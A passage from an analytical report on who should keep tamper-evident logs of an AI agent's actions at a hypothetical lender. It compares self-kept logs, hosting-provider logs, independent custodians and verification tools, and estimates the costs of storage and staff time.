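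Privacy is another argument for keeping logs oneself. When brokerages still had to give an outside party access to their electronic records, critics told the SEC that this "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". An agent's log containing payslips would be at least as sensitive.

However, an investigator may be examining the lender's own conduct. Suppose the refused applicant complains in June, and the lender finds that its harness skipped a second bureau query in March. The lender then has to decide whether to volunteer evidence against itself. Anyone with the public keys can verify the chain offline, as AGLedger's listing states, but a chain the lender had rebuilt and signed again would also pass.

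Renting storage makes the lender dependent on the provider. SIFMA, a US securities industry group, argued to the SEC that cloud storage resembles in-house storage because often only the customer can read the files. The SEC accepted that cloud companies differ from traditional record-keepers, but noted that a cloud company can still block a customer's access. FINRA staff had also found contracts that let record-keepers delete a brokerage's records, typically over unpaid fees. The SEC considers such clauses inconsistent with its rules. The lender is not a brokerage, so it should make sure its own contract rules out such deletion.

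### The hosting provider keeps the log

A hosting provider has no stake in most disputes between a lender and an applicant, and the lender's employees cannot edit the provider's copy. The provider can also keep recording when the lender's harness loses entries, and it already employs people to run and protect logging systems. A small lender might not run or protect its own logs as well as the provider does.

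To use this arrangement, the hypothetical lender would have to rebuild its agent on a platform that logs each tool call, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance exports omit API customers' prompts and replies. If that platform kept logs for only 30 days, the lender would have to export the March entries within that time to have them in June.

The hosting provider also has a conflict of interest if it developed the model and the model may be at fault. Suppose the applicant's payslip showed a monthly income of €3,200 and the model read it as €320. The best evidence of the error would be in the provider's log, and the provider might have to pay for the error. It could protect itself without falsifying anything, by keeping less detail, deleting the log sooner or taking a long time to answer requests.

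The UK Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows how a supplier's terms can restrict access to evidence. The Post Office blamed the people who ran its branches for shortfalls that later proved to be errors in the system, and hundreds were prosecuted, according to Computer Weekly. Fujitsu supplied Horizon and held its detailed transaction records. Post Office's *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from its lawyers to the public inquiry, describes how the Post Office got those records:

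- The Post Office could look up the latest 12 months itself, but had to ask Fujitsu for anything older.
- The contract included 720 requests a year, and each further request cost £225.
- Fujitsu typically took two to six weeks to answer, or up to two weeks for requests from the team handling compensation.

The Post Office usually exceeded its allowance, mostly because it needed old records to assess compensation claims. A procedure released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) limited each request to 31 days of one branch's records and postponed requests above the annual limit to the following year. Fujitsu later refunded the extra charges for July 2020 to December 2023 and agreed to stop charging for requests related to the compensation scheme.

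A lender with a hosted log could face the same problem, even though Horizon was not an AI agent. Quotas, fees and delays give a customer reasons to ask for less evidence. The lender should therefore negotiate a full export, without a fee for each request, while it is still choosing a provider.

### An evidence custodian holds the log or its checkpoints

Supporters of custodians want a record-keeper with nothing to gain from the outcome. Emirdag's draft requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. An auditor, regulator or insurer must be able to verify records without the operator's cooperation. In the June dispute, the custodian's checkpoint would expose a rewritten log even if the lender refused to help.

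Whether the custodian should hold the full log or only checkpoints depends on whether leaks or lost records are the greater risk. In the SEC's consultation, the technology company NCC Group argued that an independent party gives regulators another way to get records if a brokerage fails to produce them, and so encourages brokerages to cooperate. A custodian can supply those records only if it holds the full log. One that holds only checkpoints has no payslips to leak, but it cannot replace a log that the lender has lost.

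A custodian may learn something about the lender's business even without seeing the log's contents. In Emirdag's draft, each record has a readable header with the agent's name, the time and a sequence number. At about twenty actions per application, a custodian could use these headers to estimate how many people apply for loans each day. It would learn much less from a single nightly checkpoint.

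A custodian does not solve the problem of missing entries. If the harness never records a bureau query, the query gets no sequence number, so its absence leaves no gap. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers can reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker has taken over the recording software, but this holds only if the software had already numbered the record.

Outages are also harder to handle when the custodian receives every record. After a ten-minute outage, about 35 of the lender's records would have missed Emirdag's 300-second submission limit, and later records could not join the chain without them. The draft doesn't explain how to recover. With nightly checkpoints, the lender could send one late, although recent entries would stay unprotected for longer.

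The custodian's independence is also limited, because the operator will usually be its customer. Financial auditors have the same problem. The operator could reduce the risk by having a regulator or industry body approve the custodian. It could also give copies of the custodian's receipts to someone else, so that the custodian could not rewrite the log without contradicting them.

### Tools for checking a log that someone else runs

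Several tools let a vendor or operator run the log while a customer verifies it. They would be useful if the lender bought a finished agent whose vendor kept the log.

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that a vendor builds into its agent. Customers can check the log's hash chain without an account or the vendor's permission. A witness outside the vendor's control periodically receives the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor deletes the records from a bad day and rebuilds the chain, the log no longer matches what the witness holds.

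The project's own page, *halo-record*, overstates this by describing it as proof of completeness. The witness can reveal that the vendor deleted records the witness had already counted, but not that the recorder missed an action. A witness run by the vendor would also give customers little assurance.

Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that vendors adopt such logs because they help close sales. Kuan also sees growing pressure from insurers and from AIUC-1, a standard that Kuan says now requires tamper-evident logs of agents' actions. So far, most users of halo-record are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, and so has a commercial interest in demand for witnesses.

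AgentSystems Notary works similarly for operators. According to LangChain's *AgentSystems Notary*, the operator keeps the full text of each exchange with the model, and the tool sends a hash to a public ledger or a paid custody service. An auditor later hashes the operator's copy and compares the two hashes. Agno's *AgentSystems Notary* warns that a match does not show that the log is complete or that the original input was true. It also advises operators to check the custody service's current terms on retention and signing.

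Provenrail's *Verifiable agent observability* is aimed at freelancers and agencies that build agents for clients. The agency gives the client a bundle of records to verify, which could help settle a billing dispute. Once the client has the bundle, the agency can't change that copy. Entries from before the handover are only as well protected if there is an earlier outside checkpoint.

| Tool | Who keeps the full log | What someone else can hold |
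|---|---|---|
| halo-record | The agent's vendor | The number of records and the latest hash |
| AgentSystems Notary | The operator | A hash of each exchange, with details such as its time |
| Provenrail | The agency | A bundle of records, from the day the client receives it |
| AGLedger | The operator | The public keys, and any copy or checkpoint the operator chooses to send |

Customers should be able to run the check without buying anything from the company that produced the log. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, by the developer of another such tool, argues that a paid check would be worth no more than the log it replaced. An open-source checker meets this requirement, provided the customer gets the outside fingerprint directly from whoever holds it.

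### Combining the arrangements

Some companies already send a hosting provider's records to an outside archive. Global Relay, for example, archives Claude Enterprise conversations through Anthropic's compliance export, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. The customer's employees don't have to handle the files in transit, so they have one less opportunity to edit them. But the customer still decides whether to have the export on.

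Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the services it calls each write their own records. They treat the store that collects these records as only partly trustworthy. Operators that need to guard against a compromised custodian should register records with several custodians and check that they agree.

For the lender, a practical combination would be:

1. The harness and gateway write a full log to the lender's storage, with sensitive documents encrypted separately.
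2. Every night, the lender sends the latest chain hash to an outside auditor and has it timestamped.
3. Every week, the auditor gets the bureau's and mail company's logs and the developer's copies of the model calls, directly from those companies if they agree, and compares them with the lender's log.
4. The lender keeps an encrypted backup with a second storage company.

Dai and colleagues got the same results from their checks on all 84 runs when they used the model vendor's copies instead of their own ledger. An auditor could therefore check the model's side of the lender's log without relying on a second record that the lender also controls.

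| What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An employee changes the March score from 640 to 540 in April | The auditor's checkpoint from March |
| The harness doesn't log a second bureau query | The bureau's log |
| The harness logs a reply that the model never gave | The developer's copy, if the auditor gets it in time |
| The lender loses its log | The checkpoints show that a log existed, and the backup may restore it |
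| The agent sends a letter through an unknown mail account | None of these records |
| The bureau sends another person's credit history | None of these records, because they all contain the same wrong score |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The lender can make such a refusal less likely by requiring the bureau and the mail company, in their contracts, to keep logs and release them to the auditor.

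### What it would cost the lender

Six months of the lender's records (about 1.83 million, at 2 kilobytes each) would take up about 3.7 gigabytes. If the lender also kept a 200-kilobyte transcript for each action, including the conversation up to that point, the transcripts would add about 366 gigabytes.

Enterprise Storage Forum lists Amazon's standard storage in Ohio at $0.023 per gigabyte a month. At that price, holding all the transcripts for six months would cost about $51. CloudZero lists an archive class at $0.004, which would reduce the total to about $9.

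The lender would need to group small records into larger files before moving them to the archive class. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, that class charges for at least 128 kilobytes per file, so a 2-kilobyte record stored alone would cost as much as a 128-kilobyte one. The lender could afford to move its log if it changed storage companies. Moving all the transcripts out of AWS's Irish data centres in one month would cost about $24, because the first 100 gigabytes are free and each additional gigabyte costs $0.09.

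Staff time costs far more. The table assumes $80 an hour and uses rough estimates of the hours, so the totals are only illustrative.

| Six-month cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 2 KB records | 3.7 GB in standard storage | $0.51 |
| Storing 200 KB transcripts | 366 GB in standard storage | $51 |
| Building and running the lender's own log | 40 hours, then 4 a month | $5,120 |
| Building and running an export from a hosting provider | 16 hours, then 2 a month | $2,240 |
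| Sending and checking nightly checkpoints | 8 hours, then 1 a month | $1,120 |
| Comparing logs every week | 2 hours a week | $4,160 |

On these assumptions, the lender's own log, checkpoints and weekly comparisons would cost about $10,450, or 11 cents for each of its 91,500 loan decisions. An outside auditor's fees and the second backup would be extra. If the lender handled only 50 applications a day, its staff costs would stay roughly the same, so the cost per decision would rise to more than a dollar.

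Relying on an export would save the lender about $2,900 in staff time compared with building its own log. The hosting provider's fee would reduce that saving, perhaps only slightly, since Microsoft's published rate comes to about $27 for the lender's actions. The saving is small compared with the risk of having no record of why the agent refused an applicant.

Paying an outside service to certify every action is more expensive. ArkForge charges €599 a month for up to 500,000 proofs, enough for the lender's roughly 300,000 actions. Six months would cost €3,594. Each proof includes a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a public log, and ArkForge's *Can you prove what your AI agent just did?* states that anyone can check the timestamp and public log without relying on the company. Certifying each action leaves much less time for an undetected edit than a nightly checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints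 could give the lender most of that benefit with only about 720 proofs a month.

### Which arrangement suits which operator

An operator can reasonably rely on its own log if nobody outside the organisation will need to trust it. For example, a company whose agent sorts internal documents mainly needs the log to find faults. Keeping its own log may also be the only practical option for a defence contractor whose machines have no internet connection, though the contractor could still give printed checkpoints to an outside inspector.

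A hosting provider's log suits small companies that mostly use the provider's own apps and have nobody to run a logging system. They should export it automatically and well before the provider deletes it. The provider's log is a poor choice as the only record if the provider also developed the model and a model error could seriously harm someone.

A custodian that holds the full log is most useful when the operator might disappear or refuse to cooperate. The SEC notes that a failing brokerage may not have enough staff left to produce its records. Two companies whose agents trade with each other might also prefer a custodian they both chose, because neither would want to depend on the other's log.

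Hospitals and lenders hold data they should share as little as possible, and they usually know which auditor or regulator will examine their logs. They are therefore better off keeping the full log in-house and storing checkpoints outside the organization. If their agents make decisions about patients or borrowers, they should also regularly compare the log with other companies' records.
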